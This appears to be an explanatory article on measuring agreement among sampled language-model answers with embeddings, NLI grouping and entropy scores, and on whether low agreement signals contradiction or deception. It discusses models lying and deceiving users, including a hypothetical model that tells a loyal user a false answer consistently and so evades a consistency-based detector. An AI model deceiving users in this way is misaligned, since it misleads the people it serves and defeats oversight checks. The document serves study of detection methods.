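# Embedding similarity as a test for contradiction and deception in language model outputs

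## What the proposal claims, and the ideas needed to judge it

Embedding similarity measures how alike two texts are. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a short formula compares the lists. Engineers use the measure mostly for search and for finding duplicates. It also serves as a check on language models, which can give different answers to the same question. The check is to sample several answers, measure how similar they are, and treat low similarity as a warning that the model is contradicting itself or deceiving the user.

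Suppose someone asks a language model five times, each time in a fresh conversation, when and why the Roman Empire fell. An embedding model turns the five answers into five vectors, and the average similarity over the ten possible pairs is lower than usual for that language model's answers to other questions. Two of the answers may contradict each other, with one giving the year 476 and another 1453. All five may be true, with one about taxes and another about civil wars. The language model may have had little to go on and made up something different each time. Or it may be trying to mislead the person who asked, which is the possibility that worries people in AI safety. A low average alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

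Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025) present one current form of the proposal in *Embedding Trust*. They sample several long answers to a prompt, embed each one, and treat a wide spread of directions as a sign that the answers are not factual. They reason that if a question has a single explanation grounded in fact, independent answers should land close together, whereas invented content spreads them apart. Their target is factual error, but journalists have extended this kind of work to lying. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* describes a related method, which groups repeated answers by meaning and checks how widely they vary. That method was designed to detect arbitrary mistakes caused by the randomness of generation, such as when a chatbot that usually puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris occasionally puts it in Rome. The word "lies" in the headline is the magazine's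 addition, although Jannik Kossen, one of the researchers, did compare the method to noticing that a person tells "inconsistent stories", which is how people often catch human liars.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model assigns to a text, so that texts used in similar ways get nearby vectors. A given model's vectors all have the same length, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, whether the text is a word or a page. As *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) explains, the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account, and combines these vectors into one, often by averaging.

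Training decides which texts end up near each other. The standard method, according to the survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, is contrastive learning. The trainer takes a text x, a partner y⁺ that belongs with it, and a number of other texts y⁻ that do not, and adjusts the model so as to lower this quantity:

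loss = −log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, y⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the similarity of two embeddings, the sum runs over all the texts that do not belong with x, and τ is a small positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. When x is much closer to its partner than to any other text, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0. Training to reduce the loss therefore moves the embeddings of matched texts closer together and those of unmatched texts further apart.

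This formula has no term for truth. The training pairs determine what "belongs with" means. Zhang and colleagues list titles paired with the body of their page, posts with comments, and questions with answers. Some collections also include sentence pairs that people have labelled for their logical relation. The choice of pairs matters a good deal because, as Baidya points out, a model that has learned to put paraphrases together will not necessarily put a question near its correct answer, which may share little of its wording.

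The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling every number in b doesn't change the result, which depends only on the vectors' directions. The result is 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions.

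Many embedding models give scores in less than half of the range from −1 to 1, so their scores can't be read with −1 as "opposite meaning" and 0 as "unrelated". *e5 large*, a model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face, states that the model's similarities fall between about 0.7 and 1.0 and attributes this to the very small τ chosen in training. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user reports a score of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", and 0.82 for the meaningless string "ajkshdk" and "here". The reply in the thread is that only the order of the scores matters. A similarity of 0.8 may therefore be high for one embedding model and roughly what unrelated words get from another, so the five Roman answers can be called dissimilar only by comparison with other scores from the same model.

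### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. As *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software may then draw the next token at random according to those probabilities. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so two answers that differ in one early token can end up quite different.

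Suppose the model is about to name the Eiffel Tower's city, and only two tokens are possible, "Paris" with a raw score of 5 and "Rome" with a score of 2. The usual formula divides each score by the sampling temperature T (unrelated to τ above) and makes the probabilities proportional to exp(score/T). "Rome" then has a probability of 4.7% at T = 1, 18% at T = 2, and 1.4% at T = 0.7, the setting Bhardwaj and colleagues used for their long answers. At T = 1, five independent draws will include at least one "Rome" about 22% of the time, and all five will agree the other 78%. So agreement among a handful of samples varies by chance, even when the model and its probabilities stay the same.

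Answers can also vary for reasons other than sampling. Hydari and Iqbal add that hosted models can return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, because the provider processes requests in changing batches, which introduces small numerical differences. Fixing the random seed does not usually remove these differences. Stored memory or retrieved documents can also change what the model receives, in which case the answers no longer respond to the same prompt.

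### Contradiction, neutral and entailment

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. Researchers in natural language inference (NLI) study this relation together with two others. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for three new captions, one for each relation. Their instructions used this example:

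| Relation to "Two dogs are running through a field." | Second sentence |
|---|---|
| Entailment: it must be true if the first is | "There are animals outdoors." |
| Neutral: it may be true or false | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| Contradiction: it must be false if the first is true | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

An NLI model is a classifier trained on such pairs. It takes both texts together as input and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. An embedding model processes each text separately, and the comparison comes afterwards. Both kinds of model can score the same sampled answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, a 2026 robustness study, lists average cosine similarity and an NLI-based probability of non-contradiction as separate scores.

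How similar two texts look does not determine how they relate logically. The annotation rules in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), a project on Hebrew NLI data, count a paraphrase as entailment however much the wording differs, and a sentence that reverses a stated fact as a contradiction even if only one word has changed.

Researchers differ somewhat on how strictly to define contradiction. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) consider the logical definition, which requires that no possible world make both sentences true, too narrow for practical use. They instead count two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. By this definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat.

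Either way, the two sentences have to concern the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two reports, one of a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other of a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other if there was one boat and are neutral if there were two. They addressed this by tying both sentences to one photographed scene. Sampled answers share only a prompt, which helps but doesn't always ensure that they refer to the same event. In the Roman example, the Western Empire fell in 476 and the Eastern in 1453, so both answers are right if they refer to different halves of the empire. People also disagree about labels. When Bowman and colleagues had five people label each of some 57,000 pairs, all five agreed on 58% of them, and at least three agreed on 98%.

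The discussion so far covers pairs of statements, but it can also be impossible for three or more statements to all be true even when any two of them are compatible. This is called joint inconsistency.

### Error, lie and deception

A factual error is a false statement, whatever the model believes or intends. Much of the literature uses the term "hallucination", which Alansari and Luqman (2025) apply in *Large Language Models Hallucination* to fluent text that is inaccurate or lacks outside support. In one of their examples, a model gives Jeddah instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia. If the model also treats Jeddah as the capital in everything else it does with the topic, it has made an honest mistake.

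A model lies when it states something it represents as false. Identifying a lie therefore requires a way to tell what the model represents as true, and Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) offer a practical one in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask the model about a fact several times in a neutral setting and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the same fact into a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. One of their propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that gives that figure when asked neutrally, but writes for a client that the rate was below 5%, has lied. If the neutral answers disagree, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief on the matter and do not count a lie.

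Without such a check, the label is unreliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) consider a model whose developers have trained it to call the sky green. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to say so automatically, without any underlying belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 research agenda, goes further and says that the concept of honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true.

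Deception means causing or trying to cause someone to hold a false belief in service of a goal, and it does not require a lie. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with Valentino the night before. Comparing her answer with the facts, or with her own beliefs, would reveal no mismatch. A lie can also be true. In a story by Sartre, also in the entry, a prisoner invents a hiding place to mislead his interrogators, and the man they are looking for turns out to be there.

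### Three claims

With these terms in place, the proposal comes apart into three claims, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

1. **Contradictions lower agreement.** When sampled answers contradict one another, their embeddings lie further apart than those of compatible answers. The claim fails if contradictory texts get nearby vectors.
2. **Low agreement indicates contradiction.** When the embeddings lie far apart, the likely reason is that the answers contradict one another. Differences in emphasis, length or topic would undermine this if they spread the embeddings just as much.
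3. **Deceptive answers disagree with one another.** A model that deceives gives answers to the same prompt that vary more than honest ones. The claim fails if the model tells the same false story every time.

The words "to the same prompt" matter for the claim about deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes deception as a "strategic inconsistency", but the inconsistency in its example is between answers to two different prompts, so the phrase supports the claim less than it appears to. Asked which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, an imagined deceptive model answers Intel three times out of three. Asked again by someone who professes loyalty to AMD, it answers AMD three times out of three. An agreement score computed on the answers to the second prompt would compare AMD with AMD. In the same example, the model whose answers vary is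 the one that doesn't know and is guessing.

### Reading a detector's results

Researchers usually test claims like these by treating the score as a detector and measuring how well it separates cases they have already labelled. For example, a detector might give higher scores to sets of answers that agree less with each other. Three sets that contain a contradiction could score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless sets 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

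The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Pairing each of the 3 contradictory sets with each of the 4 harmless ones gives 12 pairs. The contradictory set at 0.9 scores higher than all four harmless sets, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 score higher than three each, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but ranks the cases in the wrong order, as it would if deceptive answers agreed with one another more than honest ones do.

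Using the detector requires choosing a threshold. At 0.5 it flags two of the three contradictory sets, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the four harmless ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but catches only one contradiction. Some studies report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, often 1%. Others, including the one by Cooney and colleagues, use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives flagged and the share of negatives not flagged. At the 0.5 threshold, the average of 67% and 75% is 71%.

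None of these figures depends on how common contradictions are, but the probability that a flagged answer set contains one does. If 20 of 1,000 answer sets contain a contradiction, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 18 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980. Although contradictions clearly lower agreement in this example, only 18 of the 116 flagged sets, about 16%, contain one.

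## How agreement among answers is turned into a number

Every agreement score turns several answers to one prompt into one number. The scores differ in what they compare and in how they combine the comparisons. For example, suppose a language model answers the question "When did the Western Roman Empire fall?" ten times. Seven answers give the year 476 and three give 1453, each in slightly different words. Suppose also that the cosine similarity between the embeddings of any two answers is 0.95 if they give the same year and 0.85 if they give different years.

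### Average cosine similarity

The simplest score is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

mean cosine = [sum of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs] / [N(N − 1)/2]

where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i. The ten Roman answers form 45 pairs, of which 24 share a year and 21 do not, and their mean cosine is (24 × 0.95 + 21 × 0.85)/45 = 0.90. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) proposes this mean as a measure of a language model's uncertainty.

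The mean cosine between pairs of answers can hide a single outlier. If all ten pairs among five answers have a cosine of 0.8, the mean is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if four of the answers have a cosine of 0.95 with one another and the fifth has a cosine of 0.575 with each of them. The standard deviation differs between the two cases. It is 0 in the first and 0.18 in the second.

*CHECKEMBED* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) combines both numbers in a rule of thumb that an answer is very likely good if the mean is above 0.9 and the standard deviation is below 0.05. The paper applies these limits loosely, since it also calls a language model very certain in an example with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The ten Roman answers, at 0.90 and 0.05, fall almost exactly on both limits, although three contradict the other seven.

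In their experiments, Besta and colleagues mostly reduce the table of cosines to one number with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Squaring removes the signs, so a cosine of −0.9 would count towards agreement as much as 0.9. This makes little difference with embedding models whose cosines are nearly always positive, though a few pairs of answers in the test on legal documents had negative cosines.

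### The semantic isotropy score

Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how evenly the embeddings spread over different directions. They compute their semantic isotropy score in four steps:

1. Write the cosine similarities of the N answers in a table K with N rows and N columns. The diagonal holds each answer's similarity to itself, which is 1.
2. Divide every entry by the trace, the sum of the diagonal, which is N.
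3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of the resulting matrix.
4. Compute the entropy −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ and divide it by log N.

Each eigenvalue is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of N perpendicular axes. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities in the entropy formula. If all the embeddings point the same way, one share is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 0. If the embeddings are all perpendicular to one another, each share is 1/N and the score is 1.

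Three answers with the same cosine c between every pair give a simple example. Dividing their matrix of cosines by 3 gives diagonal entries of 1/3 and off-diagonal entries of c/3. One eigenvalue is (1 + 2c)/3, for the direction the three answers share, and the other two are (1 − c)/3. For c = 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. Their entropy is 0.291, and dividing by log 3 = 1.099 gives a score of about 0.27. For c = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167, and the score is 0.79.

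| Cosine between every pair | Isotropy score of three answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1 |

The score rises fastest when answers first start to diverge from perfect agreement. It also depends on the range of cosines the embedding model produces. With e5 large, cosines run from about 0.7 to 1.0, so three answers can't score much above 0.58 even if they are unrelated.

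For two answers whose embeddings have cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. Replacing c with −c only swaps them, so two embeddings that pointed in exactly opposite directions would score 0, the same as two identical ones. This is because the score measures how many axes the embeddings occupy, and opposite directions lie on the same axis.

The ten Roman answers, which are split between two positions, score 0.19. Ten answers with the same mean cosine but no such split, where every pair has a cosine of 0.903, score 0.21. The isotropy score therefore barely distinguishes a split from a general scatter, and the score is slightly worse for the scatter. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried other summaries of the same table, including the Frobenius norm and the logarithm of the determinant, and most performed almost as well.

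### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to sort the answers into groups by meaning, then measure how evenly the answers divide among the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced this method, called semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The Scientific American article is based on this method.

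Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. The algorithm goes through the answers in order:

1. The first answer starts a group.
2. An NLI model compares the next answer with the first member of each existing group, once in each direction.
3. If both results are "entailment", the answer joins that group. If no group matches, the answer starts a new one.

The question is placed in front of both answers before they are compared, because a short answer such as "Paris" is not a statement by itself and entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the resulting judgements by hand on each of two datasets, about 93% and 95% were correct. Accuracy fell to 61% in a sample of 100 at a temperature of 1.5, where many of the answers were nonsensical strings of words.

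Once the groups exist, semantic entropy is the entropy of their probabilities:

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C), summed over the groups C

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a language model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over exact wordings is still 0.94. Semantic entropy adds the probabilities of the two Paris answers, so Paris has 0.9 and London 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33.

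This calculation needs the language model's own token probabilities, which some providers do not disclose. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also define a discrete version, in which p(C) is simply the share of sampled answers in the group. The ten Roman answers fall into groups of seven and three, so

SE = −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Ten answers in one group would give an entropy of 0, and ten answers in ten groups would give log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

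The algorithm uses only one of the NLI model's three labels, "entailment", and treats "neutral" and "contradiction" alike as grounds for keeping two answers apart. If the three minority answers had named civil wars as the cause and given no year, they would have been compatible with the other seven, but the semantic entropy would still have been 0.61. Even a difference in detail can split a group. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a digital television service, to which some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question.

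The order of the answers can also change the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that real NLI models match answers a little too loosely, so A may match B and B may match C while A does not match C. If B comes first, the other two join it and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, B joins it but C starts its own group, and the entropy is 0.64. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about images, avoids this dependence on order by merging every chain of matching answers into one group.

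Long answers need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other in full. Farquhar and colleagues first break a biography into separate factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times. The claim's score is the average semantic entropy across its questions.

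### Groups from embeddings

Other researchers keep the groups but form them from embeddings, partly because entailment in both directions is a strict test. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* gives the example of two accurate descriptions of what happens when ice is heated, which fail the test because they present the information in a different order.

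The simplest replacement is a threshold on cosine similarity. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) goes through the answers one by one, as in semantic entropy, but compares each with a group's representative answer by cosine similarity. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead uses K-medoids, an algorithm that builds each group around one central answer. The paper adds the question to the start of each answer before embedding it, for the same reason as Kuhn and colleagues.

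The result depends heavily on the threshold, even when the embeddings stay the same. With a threshold of 0.9, the Roman answers form the same groups of seven and three as before, and the entropy is 0.61. With 0.8, all ten answers form a single group and the entropy is 0. With 0.96, no two answers match and the entropy is 2.30, the highest possible value. *VecCISC* (2026) rejects a clustering algorithm that needs a distance threshold because, in practice, small changes to the threshold can drastically rearrange the groups.

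Evidence is mixed on whether embeddings group answers worse than NLI models do. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) tested three kinds of embedding, using cosine thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 and fixed numbers of groups, and NLI grouping did better in most configurations. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groups with human-made ones. Pairwise agreement with the human-made groups was 0.82 for embeddings and 0.85 for an NLI model on one set of answers, and 0.79 and 0.89 on another.

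### Kernel Language Entropy and its embedding version

Semantic entropy treats every difference between groups of answers as equally large. In an example from *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), it treats "Granny Smith" as being as far from "apple" as "house" is. *Kernel Language Entropy* replaces the all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity.

Each answer is a point in a network, and each pair of answers has a weighted link. The NLI model labels the pair in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to the link's weight for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The weight therefore ranges from 0 for two answers that contradict each other to 2 for two that mean the same thing.

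The next step is easiest to picture as heat flowing through the network. Heat placed on one answer spreads along the links for a time t, and more of it flows along heavier links. The amounts that reach each answer from each other answer form a matrix, the heat kernel:

K = exp(−tL), where L = D − W

Here W is the table of link weights, and D is a diagonal table of each answer's total weight. Nikitin and colleagues rescale K so that its diagonal entries are all 1/N, then take the entropy of its eigenvalues. The isotropy score is calculated the same way, except that it also divides the entropy by log N.

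Unlike semantic entropy, this score does use the difference between neutral and contradiction. With t = 0.3, a value that Nikitin and colleagues recommend as a default, the Roman example gives these results:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten mean the same | 0 | 0.15 |
| Seven give 476, three give only a cause (neutral) | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Seven give 476, three give 1453 (contradiction) | 0.61 | 1.13 |

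Nikitin and colleagues also prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their score. If the matrix entry for two answers is 0.1 when they are in the same group and 0 otherwise, the groups of seven and three produce the eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is again 0.61. The isotropy score would equal this entropy divided by log 10, or 0.27, if answers with the same year had identical embeddings and answers with different years had embeddings at a right angle. The actual score is 0.19 because the embeddings for different years are far from a right angle.

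Kernel Language Entropy can become numerically unstable on long texts. Bhardwaj and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason, because their answers were about 500 words long and overlapped heavily in what they entailed. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies a similar calculation to the alternative tokens a model could have written, linking those that do not contradict one another.

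Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, keep the heat kernel and the entropy but remove the NLI model. They calculate each link from the distance between two embeddings:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−|eᵢ − eⱼ|² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly the link between two answers weakens with distance. Sankalpana and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.7 and found that 0.1 consistently worked best. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos), so at σ = 0.1 the link's weight is exp(−100(1 − cos)). A cosine of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.37, and a cosine of 0.95 gives only 0.007. The Roman answers would have almost no links, even between those that name the same year, and the score would be close to its maximum of 2.30. At this setting, EGKE mostly counts near-duplicates. That can work for short answers, which often repeat word for word,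 especially since Sankalpana and colleagues first remove punctuation and capitalization. But a missing link in Kernel Language Entropy means that the NLI model found a contradiction, while in EGKE it means only that two embeddings are far apart.

### EigenScore

The scores described so far need a second model to embed or compare the answers. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses vectors from the language model that wrote the answers. As a language model generates text, each of its layers produces a vector of internal activations for every token. *INSIDE* uses the vector for the last token of each answer, taken from a middle layer because that worked better than vectors from the early or final layers.

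From N such vectors they compute an N-by-N covariance matrix, add a small number α = 0.001 to its diagonal, and average the logarithms of the eigenvalues:

EigenScore = (1/N) Σ log λᵢ

Higher values mean more varied answers. Chen and colleagues say they use this quantity because it rises and falls with the distribution's entropy when the vectors are normally distributed.

The small number α has a large effect on the score. An exact repeat of an answer adds no new direction, so its eigenvalue would be 0 without α. With α it is 0.001, whose base-ten logarithm is −3. Ten identical answers have one large eigenvalue, about 5.2 in one published example, and nine of 0.001, so the score is (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63. Chen and colleagues report this score both for ten correct answers and for ten answers that wrongly name the Detroit Red Wings as the team with the most Stanley Cups. The score was −1.40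 when the answers to a question about where the body absorbs iron ranged from "small intestine" to "fatty tissues".

To reduce confident repeated errors, Chen and colleagues also cut off extreme activations, the highest and lowest 0.2% for each unit in the second-to-last layer. Others compute EigenScore differently. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) averages the vectors of all the tokens in an answer and takes them by default from the last available layer, so two published EigenScore results may refer to different quantities.

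### Using the groups to choose an answer

Agreement can also be used to pick an answer instead of raising a warning. For questions with short answers, such as arithmetic problems, a common technique is to sample many solutions and return the most frequent result. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) extends this to summaries and code, where answers are rarely identical.

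Embedding-Based Agreement starts with each answer as its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups by cosine distance. It chooses how many groups to keep using the silhouette score, which compares each answer's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It then takes the largest group and returns the answer closest to that group's average embedding. If it found the two groups in the Roman example, it would return one of the seven answers that give 476, without indicating that three others disagreed.

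The agreement score also depends on which part of each answer is embedded. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) uses a similar method, but for mathematics it compares only the final results. Two correct solutions can reach the same number by different routes, and comparing the full working would lower their similarity score. Ordinary prose has no short result to extract, so the method compares whole responses.

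### Separate or joint comparison, and what it costs

Some of these scores apply a fixed formula to vectors computed separately for each answer, so two sets of answers with the same vectors always get the same score. The others use a model that takes two answers as input together, and only such a model can directly check whether the years in the two answers conflict. Its output can also depend on the order of the answers, as with the year and the full date, whereas cosine similarity is the same in either order.

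| Score | Are two answers read together? | Work after generating N answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | No | N embeddings and a cosine for each pair |
| Semantic isotropy score | No | The same, plus the eigenvalues of an N-by-N matrix |
| EGKE | No | N embeddings, a heat kernel and its eigenvalues |
| Embedding-Based Agreement | No | N embeddings and the clustering |
| EigenScore | No | Eigenvalues only, but requires access to internal activations |
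| Semantic entropy | Yes | Up to N(N − 1) runs of an NLI model |
| Kernel Language Entropy | Yes | N(N − 1) runs of an NLI model, a heat kernel and its eigenvalues |

All of these methods require several answers to each prompt, and generating them often takes the most compute. Comparing answers jointly takes more compute than embedding each one separately, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers need ten runs of an embedding model, but comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 runs of an NLI model.

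Semantic entropy usually needs fewer comparisons than checking every pair, because each new answer is compared with only one member of each group. The Roman answers form 45 possible pairs, but 11 comparisons are enough if an answer with 476 comes first, and 15 if one with 1453 does. Kuhn and colleagues say their NLI model is so much smaller than the language model they studied that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token. Farquhar and colleagues gave up part of this speed advantage when they chose GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, to judge entailment.

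The gap in running time is widest for long answers, where methods based on joint comparison often check one claim at a time. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed the scoring of 20 answers of about 500 words each. The isotropy score took 1.8 seconds, while LUQ-Atomic, which extracts individual facts from each answer and uses an NLI model to check them against the other answers, took 302 seconds. They did not run Graph Uncertainty because ten answers typically contained over 600 distinct claims, and checking every claim against every answer would have taken about 6,000 language model calls per topic. Besta and colleagues also found their embedding method 30 to 300 times faster than alternatives that compare texts token by token or sentence by sentence. EigenScore adds the least time, about 0.06 seconds per question in tests by Chen and colleagues, because it uses activations the language model has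 already computed while generating the answers.

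## What distances between texts can and cannot express

A score that compares separate embeddings first reduces each pair of texts to one number, usually a cosine, and then combines these numbers. Geometry limits what each number can represent, whichever embedding model is used. Several arguments against using cosines to find contradictions rely on such limits, but some of these arguments apply less broadly than they first appear to.

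### If contradiction meant closeness

In contradiction retrieval, a user enters a statement and wants a search system to return the passages that contradict it. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SPARSECL*, argue that cosine similarity cannot do this because it is transitive: if A is similar to B, and B to C, then A is similar to C. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, illustrate the argument with three sentences:

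- A: "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010."
- B: "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010."
- C: "In 2010, the town's population was 1,200."

Suppose sentences A and C are paraphrases of each other and both contradict B. If a high cosine similarity meant contradiction, A and C would both be close to B. They would then be close to each other, and a search system would treat them as contradictory.

Similarity is a matter of degree, so the force of this argument depends on how much closeness carries over. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the exact limit:

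cos(A, C) ≥ cos(A, B) · cos(B, C) − √[(1 − cos²(A, B)) · (1 − cos²(B, C))]

The formula means that the angle between A and C cannot exceed the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C. If both known cosines are 0.9, the cosine of A and C is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. Each of the two known angles is about 26°, so A and C are at most about 52° apart.

Two texts that are both close to a third must therefore be somewhat close to each other, but they can be less close than either is to the third. If every cosine above 0.8 counted as a contradiction, the three sentences about the town could still be classified correctly, because A and C could each have a cosine of 0.9 with B and only 0.62 with each other. In a longer chain with a cosine of 0.9 at every link, the lowest possible cosine between the first and last texts is 0.22 after three links and −0.23 after four.

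The argument becomes much stronger when there are several texts on each side. Suppose n sentences give the population as 1,200 and another n give it as 1,400. Let w be the mean cosine between sentences on the same side and c the mean cosine between sentences on different sides. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the embeddings on the two sides. The squared length of S₁ − S₂ cannot be negative, so

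2n + 2n(n − 1)w − 2n²c ≥ 0, and therefore c ≤ w + (1 − w)/n

If paraphrases on each side of a contradiction have a mean cosine of 0.8, the mean cosine between sentences on opposite sides can be at most 0.90 with two sentences per side, 0.84 with five and 0.82 with ten. Contradictions can therefore have a higher mean cosine than paraphrases, but the largest possible margin shrinks towards zero as the number of sentences grows.

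The number of dimensions also limits which patterns of distances an embedding can express. Bilu and Linial (2005), in *Monotone Maps, Sphericity and Bounded Second Eigenvalue*, cite a proof that it takes at least n dimensions to arrange two groups of n points so that every pair from different groups is closer than some threshold and every pair from the same group is farther apart. A 768-dimensional embedding therefore could not arrange two groups of 1,000 sentences this way. Bilu and Linial also prove that the distances among n points can come in any order if the space has n dimensions, so the number of dimensions restricts a handful of texts very little.

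A simpler objection is that every text has a cosine of 1 with itself, so if closeness meant contradiction, each text would contradict itself more than it contradicted any other text. The natural solution is to give each text two vectors, one for when it is the query and one for when it is a stored passage, so that its score with itself can be zero. *MOLDCAST* trains a model to do this, while *SPARSECL* adds a second measure to the cosine.

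### If contradiction meant distance

The proposal to check a language model by whether its answers agree relies on the opposite assumption, that contradictory answers lie far apart. The transitivity argument does not apply here because, as Banerjee and Usbeck point out, two texts can both be far from a third and still lie close together. If only the population mattered, the three sentences would fit on a line, with A and C at 1,200 and B at 1,400.

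Unrelated texts are also far apart. A sentence about the town's population and a soup recipe do not contradict each other, yet they have much less in common than A and B do. Distance puts paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated texts on one scale. If contradictions lie between paraphrases and unrelated texts, any threshold that flags contradictions also flags unrelated texts. If contradictions lie beyond unrelated texts, a threshold works, but then two sentences that differ in one number must be farther apart than two that share nothing. There is no reason to expect that arrangement from an embedding model that places texts with similar uses near each other, and in practice such a model often places a sentence very close to its negation.

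The problem is worse in longer texts, because distance mostly reflects how much of the text has changed, and a contradiction may depend on a single word. Suppose a model embeds a 500-word answer by averaging 500 token vectors of length 1. Replacing one of these vectors moves the average by at most 2/500, or 0.004. In a real model, changing a token also changes the vectors of the tokens around it, so the shift may be larger. Even so, changing only 476 to 1453 will tend to keep an answer near the original, while an accurate answer that discusses taxes instead of civil wars replaces hundreds of tokens.

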